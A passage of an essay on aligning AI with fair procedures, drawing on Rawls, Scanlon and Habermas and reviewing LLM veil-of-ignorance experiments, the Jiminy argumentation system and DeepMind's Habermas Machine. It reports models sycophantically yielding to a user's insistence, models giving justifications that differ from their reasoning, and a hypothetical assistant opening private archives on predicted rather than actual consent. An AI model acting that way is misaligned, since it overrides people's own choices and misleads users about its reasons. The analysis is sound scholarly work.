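Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. They expect these principles to vary with context and to be ones that people with different values can justify to each other. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that rules about the scope of each party's claims raise the question of who should write them. It favours fair social deliberation and principles that people actively endorse.

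A simulated bargain could help to apply such principles, but it is a doubtful source for them. The same is true of some established training methods. According to the research group MINT, its members Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI do not give controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. A developer could add a veil-of-ignorance test to that list, but would still have chosen the test, and the model would apply it on everyone else's behalf.

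### Comparing objections one by one

Scanlon's contractualism can be used to compare claims once we know whose they are. To use it as a procedure, a system would list the possible rules, find everyone each rule would burden, and state the strongest objection each person could make on their own behalf. It would then look for the rule whose strongest objection is the weakest.

Scanlon does not add different people's objections together. In his example, heavy equipment has fallen on a man's arm in a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His complaint outweighs each viewer's, no matter how many viewers there are.

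Maximin would protect this man too, but it looks at how well off people are, while Scanlon's test looks at what they can object to. Here are two invented cases:

| Case | Rule P | Rule Q | Maximin | Highest sum | Strongest single objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One against one | Ann 10, Ben 20 | Ann 9, Ben 50 | P | Q | Probably Ben's, against P |
| One against a hundred | Ann 40, the others 50 each | Ann 10, the others 51 each | P | Q | Ann's, against Q |

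In the first case, Ann can object that rule Q takes something from the person who is already worst off. But she loses one point under Q, while Ben loses 30 under P and is left not far above her. Many people would think Ben has the better objection. Scanlon gives no formula for weighing a small loss to someone badly off against a large loss to someone better off, so a programmer would have to invent one. In the second case, a hundred people each lose one point under P. Their objections would outweigh Ann's if we added them up, but Scanlon's test does not allow that.

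The two methods also need different predictions. For maximin, the system has to predict how well off each person would be under each rule. For Scanlon's test, it must also identify each person's reasons for objecting to a rule, which may depend on whether they relied on a promise or brought the problem on themselves. A language model could help by suggesting objections the design team hasn't thought of.

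A system cannot determine which objections are reasonable by predicting who would complain. An applicant who has learned to expect little may accept a rule that she could reasonably reject, while someone used to getting their own way may reject a fair one. A model trained on a town's complaint records would protect the second person better than the first.

### Language models behind the veil

A language model has no class, income or childhood, so it might seem to be behind a veil already. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that such a model could offer a "view from everywhere". The model's training text contains a vast number of identities, whereas Rawls tried to reach impartiality by taking identities away.

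Neuman does not assume that the result is impartial. A model that recommends redistribution might be reasoning as Rawls wanted, but its explanation could sound the same if it were averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the views of the educated English speakers who wrote much of that text, or using language about fairness that its developers rewarded.

To tell these apart, Neuman proposes giving a model the same problem under different conditions:

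- **Default:** the model has no assigned identity.
- **Situated:** researchers tell it that it is, for example, rich or poor, an employer or a worker.
- **Veiled:** it does not know which position it will occupy.
- **Equal odds:** it has the same chance of being each person.

The last two conditions separate Rawls from Harsanyi, since known, equal odds favour the average-utility rule. Neuman would also use invented groups, such as Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated populations, incomes and health, so that a model could not rely on what people usually say about familiar groups. If its choices changed when researchers added familiar names to the same figures, it would be responding to the names. Neuman also wants to compare models before and after the later stages of training to find which stage produces the apparent impartiality. The paper proposes these tests but reports no results from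 them.

In *Fairness Behind the Veil* (2025), Dong, Ma and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with four open models: deepseek-r1, gemma3, phi4 and qwen3. Each model was told that it would be placed at random in the high-income or the low-income group, and then chose between four societies. The last two columns of the table apply the measure of caution from the home-help example. They give the certain income worth as much as an even chance of either income.

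| Society | High income | Low income | Average | Certain equivalent, r = 1 | Certain equivalent, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $31,600 | $18,200 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $42,400 | $40,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 | $41,800 | $41,200 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

All four models avoided A, the most unequal society. Gemma3 and qwen3 favoured B or C, and phi4 consistently chose D. A slightly cautious version of Harsanyi's chooser would also avoid A, preferring B when r is 1 and C when r is 2, so avoiding A does not make a model Rawlsian. Only D fits maximin, but Harsanyi's chooser would also pick D if r were above about 3.9.

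Dong and colleagues then gave each society low, moderate or high social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. Each model made 100 choices from the twelve combinations. Phi4 chose D with high mobility every time, although everyone in D has the same income and so no one can move to a higher one. Qwen3 chose C with moderate mobility 26 times and never chose C with high mobility. In 135 of the 400 choices, the four models picked a combination that offered a worse chance of rising than another with the same incomes. Someone behind the veil would have no reason to do this, unless they took "mobility" to include the risk of falling.

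In the final survey, the models knew their starting position and could migrate. When they started with $100,000 in society A, they stayed only 8 times out of 100, although no other society paid anyone more than $60,000. Most people would be more reluctant to give up that much money. Telling a model that it is rich does not seem to give it a rich person's interests, which gives some support to Neuman's idea. But Rawls' parties are also rational, and a third of the choices in the second survey are hard to explain as rational.

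*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from 2024 did not prioritise maximin allocations and accepted more inequality than people did. When AI agents repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, the agents' judgements depended on the model running them and the language of their personas.

Researchers who add a veil of ignorance to a single prompt could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the veil. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, re-examined the finding that GPT-4o seldom gave utilitarian answers to the trolley dilemma, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves several. The question "Should I…?" had often triggered a safety refusal, which made the model look opposed to the utilitarian choice. When asked in other ways, such as whether the act was morally permissible, all four OpenAI models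 in the new test converged on utilitarian answers.

The number of models consulted may also affect the answer. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models endorsed utilitarian choices more often after discussing a dilemma in a group than when they answered alone. One of Rawls' parties could stand in for all the others, but a developer who uses language models has to decide how many to consult.

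### Predicted consent

Even a model with no interests can be wrong about what other people want. Neuman notes that affluent, literate people produce and preserve more text than others, and that outsiders wrote many of the descriptions of marginalised groups. Asking a model to speak as a poor woman doesn't give it her experience. It may repeat the vocabulary people associate with her, or match the average survey answer of people like her, without making the trade-offs she would.

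*AI as Respondent*, a 2026 conference paper, tested models on a survey in which people rated descriptions of families, giving the models personas based on real respondents. The models reproduced the general pattern of human ratings, such as higher scores for families with better communication. But their ratings varied much less than people's did, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6, and they understated the differences between social groups. Such a model is therefore likely to miss the people who would refuse a proposal, and these are the people a system that looks for consent most needs to identify.

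Suppose an assistant opens 2,000 private archives a year because it predicts that their owners would agree. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it opens 100 archives a year against their owners' wishes. If it is wrong about 3 per cent of the majority and 23 per cent of a minority that owns a tenth of the archives, its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent, but 46 of those 100 archives belong to the minority.

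Better data might reduce these errors, but even a perfect prediction would not be consent. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements is weak against a system that only uses the veil to compare general rules. It is much stronger against the assistant that opens Chloe's archive, because the assistant treats its prediction as her permission. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without asking because the operation is for the patient's benefit and cannot wait. Chloe's employer, however, also profits from the search, and her privacy is partly meant to let her refuse for reasons nobody else finds convincing.

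The assistant's explanation may not help her much either. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine models respond to 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas and then defend their answers against critical questions. The models generally did this well. But every model whose reasoning the researchers could examine justified its answer with a different type of argument from the one in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Henselmans and colleagues connect Levine and colleagues' proposal with a "soft" version of Habermas' programme because it anticipates people's counterarguments, whereas Habermas wanted actual discourse with those affected.

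As a safeguard, Levine and colleagues suggest that several AI systems could each argue for a different affected party, and a committee of people could accept or reject the bargain the systems reach. This would catch some bad predictions, though the committee might not include anyone the decision affects. Neuman would limit models to giving advice, and calls it "technocratic ventriloquism" when they represent people who have no voice in the decision. A government that has a duty to consult a community cannot meet that duty by asking a model what the community would say.

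The town could still use a model to predict the objections the daughter next door might make to losing her father's hours, and then phone her to ask whether the prediction was right. If nobody could reach her in time, the town could act on the prediction for a week, tell her it had done so, and change the decision if she objected.

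## What discourse ethics demands of a machine

Phoning the daughter checks a prediction, and it may also bring up something nobody at the town hall had considered. She may say that her father dreads being washed by her, which would change how everyone sees the case. Habermas thinks people need to learn from each other in this way before they can agree on a norm, and he criticised Rawls for designing a procedure that leaves out this learning.

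### The exchange of 1995

Habermas opened his debate with Rawls in the *Journal of Philosophy* with *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*. He described it as part of a family quarrel because he shared Rawls' aims and accepted his main results. His objections concerned the original position, where the parties think only of their own side's advantage but represent citizens who have a sense of justice and sometimes respect other people's interests on principle. Habermas doubted that rational egoists could understand such citizens. He also objected to counting basic rights among the primary goods, because people enjoy a right such as free speech only by exercising it and cannot hold a stock of it as they hold money.

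Habermas' objection to the veil itself matters most for machines. Because the veil makes the parties think alike from the start, they cannot learn anything from one another. The theorist's assumptions about what a citizen is and which goods matter therefore have to be right from the beginning. In a discourse, people keep their knowledge of themselves and work towards a common view by looking at the norm from everyone else's position. Habermas had already complained in 1983 that Rawls, like Kant, reasons alone. Rubio Carracedo's *«Posición original» y «acción comunicativa»* finds that earlier charge partly accurate and partly exaggerated.

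Rawls replied in the same issue (the reply is now a chapter of *Political Liberalism*, 2005) that the original position is only a device for thinking, and that the parties' choice settles nothing by itself. Actual citizens should consider everyone else's arguments and then judge whether the device describes a fair choice and whether its results fit their convictions. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* finds the same shift in Rawls' later work, where the justification depends less on what the parties choose and more on whether an uncommitted reader finds the whole construction persuasive. Rawls also argued that Habermas' procedure is less neutral than it looks, since anyone who demands equal participation and freedom from coercion already holds substantive views about justice.

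Both of Rawls' replies are good, but the first defends a theory that critics had debated publicly for more than twenty years. A machine that simulates a debate between imagined stakeholders and then acts on the result has completed only the step that Rawls said settles nothing. His defence would apply to the machine if real people could inspect the simulation, dispute how it portrayed them and change the rule. The second reply also applies to the machine, because someone has decided which stakeholders to simulate, how long they argue and what counts as winning.

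Habermas has another reason to think that a simulation is not enough. In *A Genealogical Analysis of the Cognitive Content of Morality*, he compares agreement about facts with agreement about norms. If well-informed engineers agree that a bridge will hold, their agreement is evidence that it will, but does not help to hold it up, whereas agreement on a norm helps to make the norm valid. Simulated engineers might therefore get the bridge right, but simulated applicants cannot supply the agreement that a rule for home help needs. In an earlier passage, which Monti (2026) quotes in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Habermas insists that justifying norms "requires that a real discourse be carried out", even though the word "could" in (D) seems to leave room for prediction.

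### (U) as a specification

Suppose the town wants its software to reduce an applicant's hours whenever an adult son or daughter lives within walking distance. An engineer who took (U) literally would have to:

1. list everyone the norm would affect;
2. ask each of them what they need and value, in their own words;
3. forecast the effects and side effects of applying the norm in every case;
4. compare it with other possible norms;
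5. find out whether each person could accept it without pressure.

Only the 1983 version of (U) requires the fourth step, but people can hardly judge a norm without asking what the alternatives are.

Software is most useful for the forecast. Judging a human norm by its "general observance" is an idealisation, because people break rules. Software applies its rule every time, so a forecast that assumes general observance is realistic. A simulation might suggest that some sons and daughters would move away or hide their addresses. But the forecast can also show that the list of affected parties was too short. If many daughters gave up shifts, their employers and colleagues would be affected too. The engineer then has to go back to the first step, and it is unclear how far to follow the consequences.

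Asking people about their needs is more difficult, because Habermas expects participants to revise how they describe themselves and others as they talk. The daughter may begin by saying that she needs her shifts. After listening to her father and a professional carer, she may realise that she would happily cook for him every evening but cannot bear to be his nurse. An optimiser that relied on a form she filled in at the start would satisfy the wrong need. The town could ask her again after the discussion, but by then the participants would have worked out most of what the optimiser was supposed to determine.

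The engineer also cannot list all the alternatives. The father might suggest paying the neighbour who already looks in on him, an option nobody had put in the database. A comparison can therefore show that a norm is worse than some known alternative, but not that it is the best available.

(U) also has no stopping rule. Habermas thinks people could continue an argument indefinitely, and that anyone who makes a claim has a duty to defend it against future objections. People can also dispute what counts as a good argument, so the engineer cannot fix a scoring function and end the discussion when the score stops improving. In practice the town needs a deadline, but a deadline favours people who can make their case quickly, so the townspeople should discuss the deadline too.

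The last step requires each individual to answer yes or no, and nobody else can answer for them. If a norm affects 40 people and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of accepting it, the chance that all 40 accept is only about 45 per cent. Discussion should improve the odds, but if someone still refuses, (U) does not provide a second-best norm, and the town must still allocate next week's hours. In his work on law, Habermas accepted majority votes as interim results, on the understanding that the minority can go on arguing.

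People may also say yes for the wrong reason. An applicant who relies on the town for help with bathing may accept whatever it proposes. Habermas would not count this as agreement, but it looks the same in a log file as a yes from someone convinced by the arguments. Secret ballots and asking people for their reasons would reduce the problem but not remove it.

An engineer can still use the specification to find out that a norm has not passed, which is much easier than proving that it has. The software could keep one list of affected people not yet consulted and another of unanswered objections, and not apply the new norm until both are empty.

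### Norms that attack and defend one another

The formal tool closest to a discourse is an argumentation system, which stores a set of arguments, records which ones attack which, and calculates which can be accepted together. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) uses one to combine the moral views of several stakeholders in a single machine. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", software that puts forward the stakeholder's norms and claims. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) develops the design further.

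In their example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and their norms, together with what the house observes, produce five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | This is bad behaviour, so alert the parents and leave the police out of it | B |
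| B | Law | This is illegal behaviour, so alert the police | A and C |
| C | Manufacturer | Protect customers' privacy, so do not alert the police | B |
| D | Teenager | If the drug is medicine, smoking it does not count as illegal | B |
| E | The house's observations | The smoking is recreational | D |

A set of arguments can stand if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks one of them. The system looks for such sets that it cannot enlarge, and here it finds two. The house alerts the police if B and E stand, but not if A, C and E stand. Suppose the house cannot determine why the teenager is smoking, which removes E. Nothing then attacks D, so D defeats B and the only remaining solution is A, C and D. Whether alerting the police is an option therefore depends on a sensor reading and a guess about the teenager's motives.

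With E in place, the attacks alone do not decide the outcome, so Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the norms. In their example, legality comes first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and finally health. They then apply what they call the democratic principle, under which one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. B promotes legality and health, while A and C together promote the other four values and health. Legality outranks every value that A and C promote, so B wins and the house alerts the police.

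Despite its name, the democratic principle compares only the highest value on each side when all the values are ranked in a single order, so it makes no difference that one side has two values and the other five. If privacy ranked first instead of legality, the house would not alert the police. Liao and colleagues' alternative, the elitist principle, compares only the lowest values. Health is the lowest on both sides, so the elitist principle produces a tie.

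The later version relies less on a ranking, according to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). Jiminy first checks whether the attacks between arguments already resolve the dilemma, as they did without E. If not, it combines the stakeholders' norms. For example, the law might classify the smoking as medical treatment, and the manufacturer might have a norm against reporting medical treatment. Neither norm settles the case alone, but together they imply that the house should not alert the police. Jiminy applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context only if this step also fails.

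An argumentation system can show people its arguments, so the teenager would learn that E defeated his argument and could dispute E. The rest of the explanation in Liao and colleagues' example is less helpful, since the system rejects A because it accepts B, and accepts B partly because it rejects A. The actual reason is the ranking of values, so a useful explanation has to include it.

Jiminy also omits much of what Habermas requires of a discourse. A friend who had been smoking with the teenager would have no avatar. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders may not have equal opportunities, since whoever writes their norms last can take advantage of knowing everyone else's. An avatar cannot be sincere, and the manufacturer may have written "do good to our consumers" while thinking of sales. The design also assumes that stakeholders' values stay the same for the life of the system,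 so nobody can learn from the debate. Liao and colleagues call the resulting consistent set of arguments an agreement, although the parents and the manufacturer both opposed alerting the police.

A practical reason for using avatars is that a machine may have to act before anyone could reply to a message. That justifies a provisional decision, but the family could still discuss it the next day and change the norms.

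Formalising a dispute also gives power to whoever writes the formulas. Someone decides which stakeholders have avatars, which values the system includes and how they rank, but the output looks like a result of logic. People who cannot read the notation are at a disadvantage even if their objections are good. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the values and priorities, and suggest that users could set the order in less critical systems. But the user of a smart home is presumably the parent who bought it, which leaves the teenager with one argument inside the family's avatar. Residents who only receive the system's decisions also lose the chance to understand the moral reasons by arguing about them.

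One argument for formal methods is that people can find and dispute an explicit ranking more easily than a committee's unwritten priorities. That helps only if they can read the ranking in plain language and have the authority to change it. Formal methods are safest where people already largely agree, or where the system only helps them discuss a question.

### Can a language model take part?

A language model seems to solve some of these problems. It can produce arguments that nobody wrote in advance and answer objections in ordinary words, so a resident can argue with it without learning logic. This leaves open whether it would be a participant in the discourse or just a tool the participants use.

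Monti argues that it cannot be a participant. He starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, their actual use of it. Habermas extended the idea of competence to communication. A competent speaker knows how to make validity claims that others can challenge. Language models perform very well, but Monti thinks they lack this competence, because each validity claim depends on a relation to the world that they do not have:

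- A claim to truth depends on access to the natural world, and a model has only the texts it learned from.
- A claim to rightness depends on belonging to a social world as one person among others.
- A claim to sincerity depends on having inner states that the speaker's conduct can confirm or contradict.

Monti adds that a model cannot revise its own guiding rules. If its developers ban a word, the model cannot use the word or contest or change the ban. Monti therefore calls such systems "linguistic machines", which produce communicative performances without being communicative agents. Better explanations, for example showing which training sources mattered most for a chatbot's answer, would narrow this gap. The user would at least be treated as someone who is owed reasons. But the exchange would still not be reciprocal, since the model cannot become convinced of anything along with the user.

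Parts of this argument are weaker than others. A model connected to a thermometer or to the town's records can check some claims against the world. Models can also criticise a rule in conversation, although they usually have no power to change it. The claim about inner states depends on an unresolved debate about machine minds. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) takes no side in that debate.

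Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also provide the basis for a better reply. They argue that different kinds of utterance have different standards of validity, and their account does not assume that a machine has intentions. "It's raining" is true if it is raining. Advice to seek therapy is good if therapy would serve an end the listener has reason to pursue. We can assess both without knowing anything about the speaker's mind. A reason doesn't become worse because a machine produced it, and people who find it convincing can adopt and defend it themselves.

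If a chatbot, rather than the case worker, asked the hip patient to give up two hours, he could still ask whether another woman really needs them and whether the office is entitled to ask him. On sincerity, he wants to know whether the office is using the request to cover for a budget cut, so the chatbot's inner life doesn't matter. The office can vouch for the chatbot's message just as it vouches for a printed letter.

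This reply works well if the office takes responsibility for what the chatbot tells people. That is harder than taking responsibility for a letter, because staff read a letter before sending it, while the chatbot produces its reasons during thousands of conversations. The office would have to let patients take any of those reasons to a person with the authority to correct it. Even then, the model could only supply arguments. It receives no home help, so the norm does not affect it, and its agreement could not replace a patient's.

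The reply does not address a further concern of Monti's. People interpret their needs in a shared language, and chatbots now supply some of it. If the daughter prepares for the town's meeting with a chatbot, it may suggest that she describe her problem as "burnout" or a "failure to set boundaries", and she may come to see it that way. A friend might do the same, but the friend could also change her own mind as they talked. Developers can choose the moral vocabulary of a system that talks to millions of people, and users cannot argue back on equal terms. Monti considers this a new form of domination. It would affect the second step of (U) before the town had asked anyone a question.

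### Can a model defend its answer?

If people are to treat a model's reasons as contributions, the model should at least be able to answer challenges to them. Henselmans and colleagues tested this on the 200 moral dilemmas described earlier. For each answer, a judge model identified the type of argument and generated the critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely those consequences are. The tested model then responded, and two judge models scored its response on whether the claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

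The study produced 6,778 scored results. The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and people reviewed the disagreements. The nine models' average scores ranged from 0.71 (Llama 3.3) to 0.89 (GPT-5.4) on a scale from 0 to 1. About 18 per cent of the results failed at least one criterion, and two models produced two-thirds of those results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both averaged 0.79, but Claude failed 54.8 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 4.3 per cent.

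Claude's high failure rate may not be as bad as it sounds. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones, but they contained more words such as "might" and "could". Models contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1 per cent of the results. When they gave ground under questioning, they usually narrowed or hedged a claim. The scoring treated such narrowing as a weakness, but in a discourse, narrowing a claim after a good objection is a sensible way to move towards agreement. Henselmans and colleagues make this point and acknowledge that their scores cannot separate a justified concession from an evasive one. The dilemmas also involved no real affected party who could accept or reject the concession.

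The models defended the reasoning that preceded their answers slightly better than the justifications they gave afterwards. The justifications appealed to consequences in roughly 16 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for the earlier reasoning. A patient who challenged a chatbot's stated reason might therefore be arguing about something that played little part in the decision. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for GPT-5.4, the model with the highest score, because its developer encrypts the reasoning.

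Habermas' condition that only better reasons should count means that a machine taking part in a discussion should not change its position just because someone insists. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) distinguishes this kind of giving in from revising a position because of a new argument. In a small test on contested moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view, and scored poorly on whether they had a principled basis for doing so. In a meeting, a machine that gave way to insistence would give more influence to whoever complained the most.

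### Do models deliberate with one another?

A group of models might correct some of these faults by arguing among themselves. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared groups of five models with people who had attended real citizens' assemblies on twelve topics, including climate policy, healthcare and a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. The groups had eleven configurations, drawn from five families of late-2025 models. Each configuration ran five times on each topic under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs. In one condition the models only answered a survey twice. In the other two they also discussed the topic for two rounds, with either a brief or a detailed instruction to deliberate.

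The survey asked participants to rate statements about the topic and then to rank policies. Flechtner used the answers to calculate the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also rank the policies alike. For two people, it is

1 − 2 × |agreement on considerations − agreement on policies|

where each kind of agreement is a correlation. If two residents' ratings correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings at 0.7, the index is 0.8. If their rankings correlate at only 0.3, it is 0. Two people who disagree equally about both get a perfect score of 1. The index therefore rewards a shared understanding of what the disagreement is about, which is a much weaker requirement than the acceptance Habermas wants.

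| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in the index | 0.099 | 0.029 with detailed instructions |
| Differences between participants at the start | 18.8 | about 6.5 |
| Change in those differences | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The models were about as respectful and as ready to give reasons as people were, though the human score for discussion comes from a separate event, a European deliberative poll. But the models gained less than a third as much on the index, and at the start they differed from one another only about a third as much as people did. Their largest gain was on the Fremantle bridge. On more contested questions, such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, the index fell. With so few topics, these individual results are only suggestive. In the transcripts, the models mostly elaborated a position they already shared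 and seldom defended incompatible views.

Five copies of a model are closer to Rawls' parties than to Habermas' participants, and their similarity would not trouble Rawls. If the town used them to test a norm, it would learn little from their agreement about whether residents with different lives could accept that norm.

Flechtner also tried to create disagreement by giving each model opinions based on those of real assembly members. In these 60 discussions, the initial differences rose to 27.7, more than among people, but the index did not improve. The models came to agree more about the considerations (a gain of 0.066, compared with 0.077 for people) but not about the policies, where people had gained 0.104. Flechtner suggests that the models were adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions. The data don't establish this, because they measure only which kind of agreement changed. This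 part of the study also covered just three topics and two models.

Flechtner concludes that models can support people's deliberation but should not count as deliberators themselves. Discourse ethics leads to much the same conclusion. In the town's meeting, a model could translate for an applicant, point out an objection that nobody had answered, or work out how a proposed rule would affect next month's hours. The daughter would still have to say for herself whether she could accept the rule.

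## The Habermas Machine: a language model that drafts group agreements

The best-known system to use a language model in this supporting role is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree about a political question find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants write opinions, criticise drafts and vote. The machine writes the drafts, like a mediator who meets each side in private and then proposes terms that everybody might accept.

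### How the machine drafts a statement

A group usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round had these steps:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
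4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows members drafts that do well.
5. Members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winner.
7. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and members rank those too.
8. Members choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

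The team made both models by further training Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022, on people's opinions and ratings. The larger and newer Gemini 1.5 Pro performed worse when the researchers gave it only instructions, so the extra training mattered. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated election raised people's approval the most.

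### From scores to rankings

Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had built an earlier version that didn't hold elections. Its reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with a draft, and a welfare function combined these scores. The researchers could set the function anywhere between a utilitarian average and a Rawlsian minimum, which counts only the member who agrees least. With invented scores for three people, the choice might look like this:

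| Draft | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average | Lowest | Members who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The average selects X and the minimum selects Y. In practice, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the functions. When they left out some members' opinions without telling them, those members were more likely to reject the result, so the drafts depended on what particular people had written.

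The developers later gave two reasons for switching to rankings. Adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, which is questionable, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Suppose Cara writes a much angrier opinion, and the model now predicts scores of 0 for X and 0.9 for Y from her. Y now has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.6. Her ranking hasn't changed, so a vote still selects X by two to one. But a vote also treats mild and intense dislike the same, so the new system cannot give priority to the most dissatisfied member.

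The system can count the rankings with the Schulze method, which starts by comparing the candidate statements in pairs. This helps because language models often produce several nearly identical drafts, which could split the vote. Suppose seven residents are choosing a rule for the town's home help. Four want to count a relative's help only if the relative has agreed to give it. The machine has drafted this rule in two wordings, and two of the four put each wording first. The other three residents want to ignore relatives altogether. If only first choices counted, the rule that ignores relatives would win with 3 votes against 2 and 2. In paired comparisons, either wording beats that rule by 4 to 3.

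Paired comparisons can also go round in a circle. Suppose the residents rank three other statements as follows:

| Number of residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method breaks this circle by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A to C, through B, has a strength of 5 votes, while C's direct win over A has only 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win has 5 votes and the chain from B to A, through C, has a strength of 4. A therefore wins.

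If the machine had never drafted B, however, C would have beaten A. The Schulze method does not satisfy the condition in Arrow's theorem that the choice between two options should not depend on other options. The model that writes the drafts therefore has some influence over the result, even though it does not vote.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155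 raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The human mediators were amateurs, and they had no critique round. They could not ask people what they meant or try something else when people objected, which is much of a mediator's skill. The 56 per cent therefore shows only that the machine was somewhat better at writing a statement from a set of written opinions.

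The critiques seem to improve the machine's statements. In three sets of groups with 1,692 members in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first draft 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time. They might have liked the revision more only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. After writing critiques, these people ranked statements from two versions of the machine, and preferred those from the version that had been given their critiques. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to what Habermas had in mind, because people's objections changed the group's final statement.

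The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the larger side adds 40 points in a group of five, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move for every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Members reported moving closer to the group's view in 30 per cent of rounds and not changing their view in 60 per cent.

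Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their groups did not become less divided. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation does more to reduce division than exposure to other people's views. That seems right, but these people couldn't reply to one another, so the machine has still not been tested against ordinary conversation. The human mediators may have been just as good at reducing division. In rounds where the group preferred the human's statement, members' views converged by a similar amount, which suggests that the process matters more than who drafts the statement.

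### Whose view the statements reflected

About three-quarters of the rounds in the main experiments began with a disagreement. To find out which side the statements favoured, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the minority's weight in each statement. If the majority's opinions average 1 and the minority's average −1, a statement at 0.42 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, because 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × (−1) = 0.42. A statement at 0.28 gives it a weight of 0.36.

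The researchers found that the minority had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, which matched its average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revisions. Members of the minority presumably had more to complain about in the first drafts, and the machine revised them in response.

The members themselves tended to move the other way, towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that people had moved because they saw too many statements that leaned towards the majority. People may give way more easily once a statement acknowledges their view. A minority might welcome that, or might later feel that it had traded its position for a sympathetic sentence. The weights can't show whether this happened, because they measure which side a text leans towards and not whether it states the minority's reasons,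 and a draft could give the minority more weight just by hedging.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the team held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Approval of the statements was about as high as before, and division fell again.

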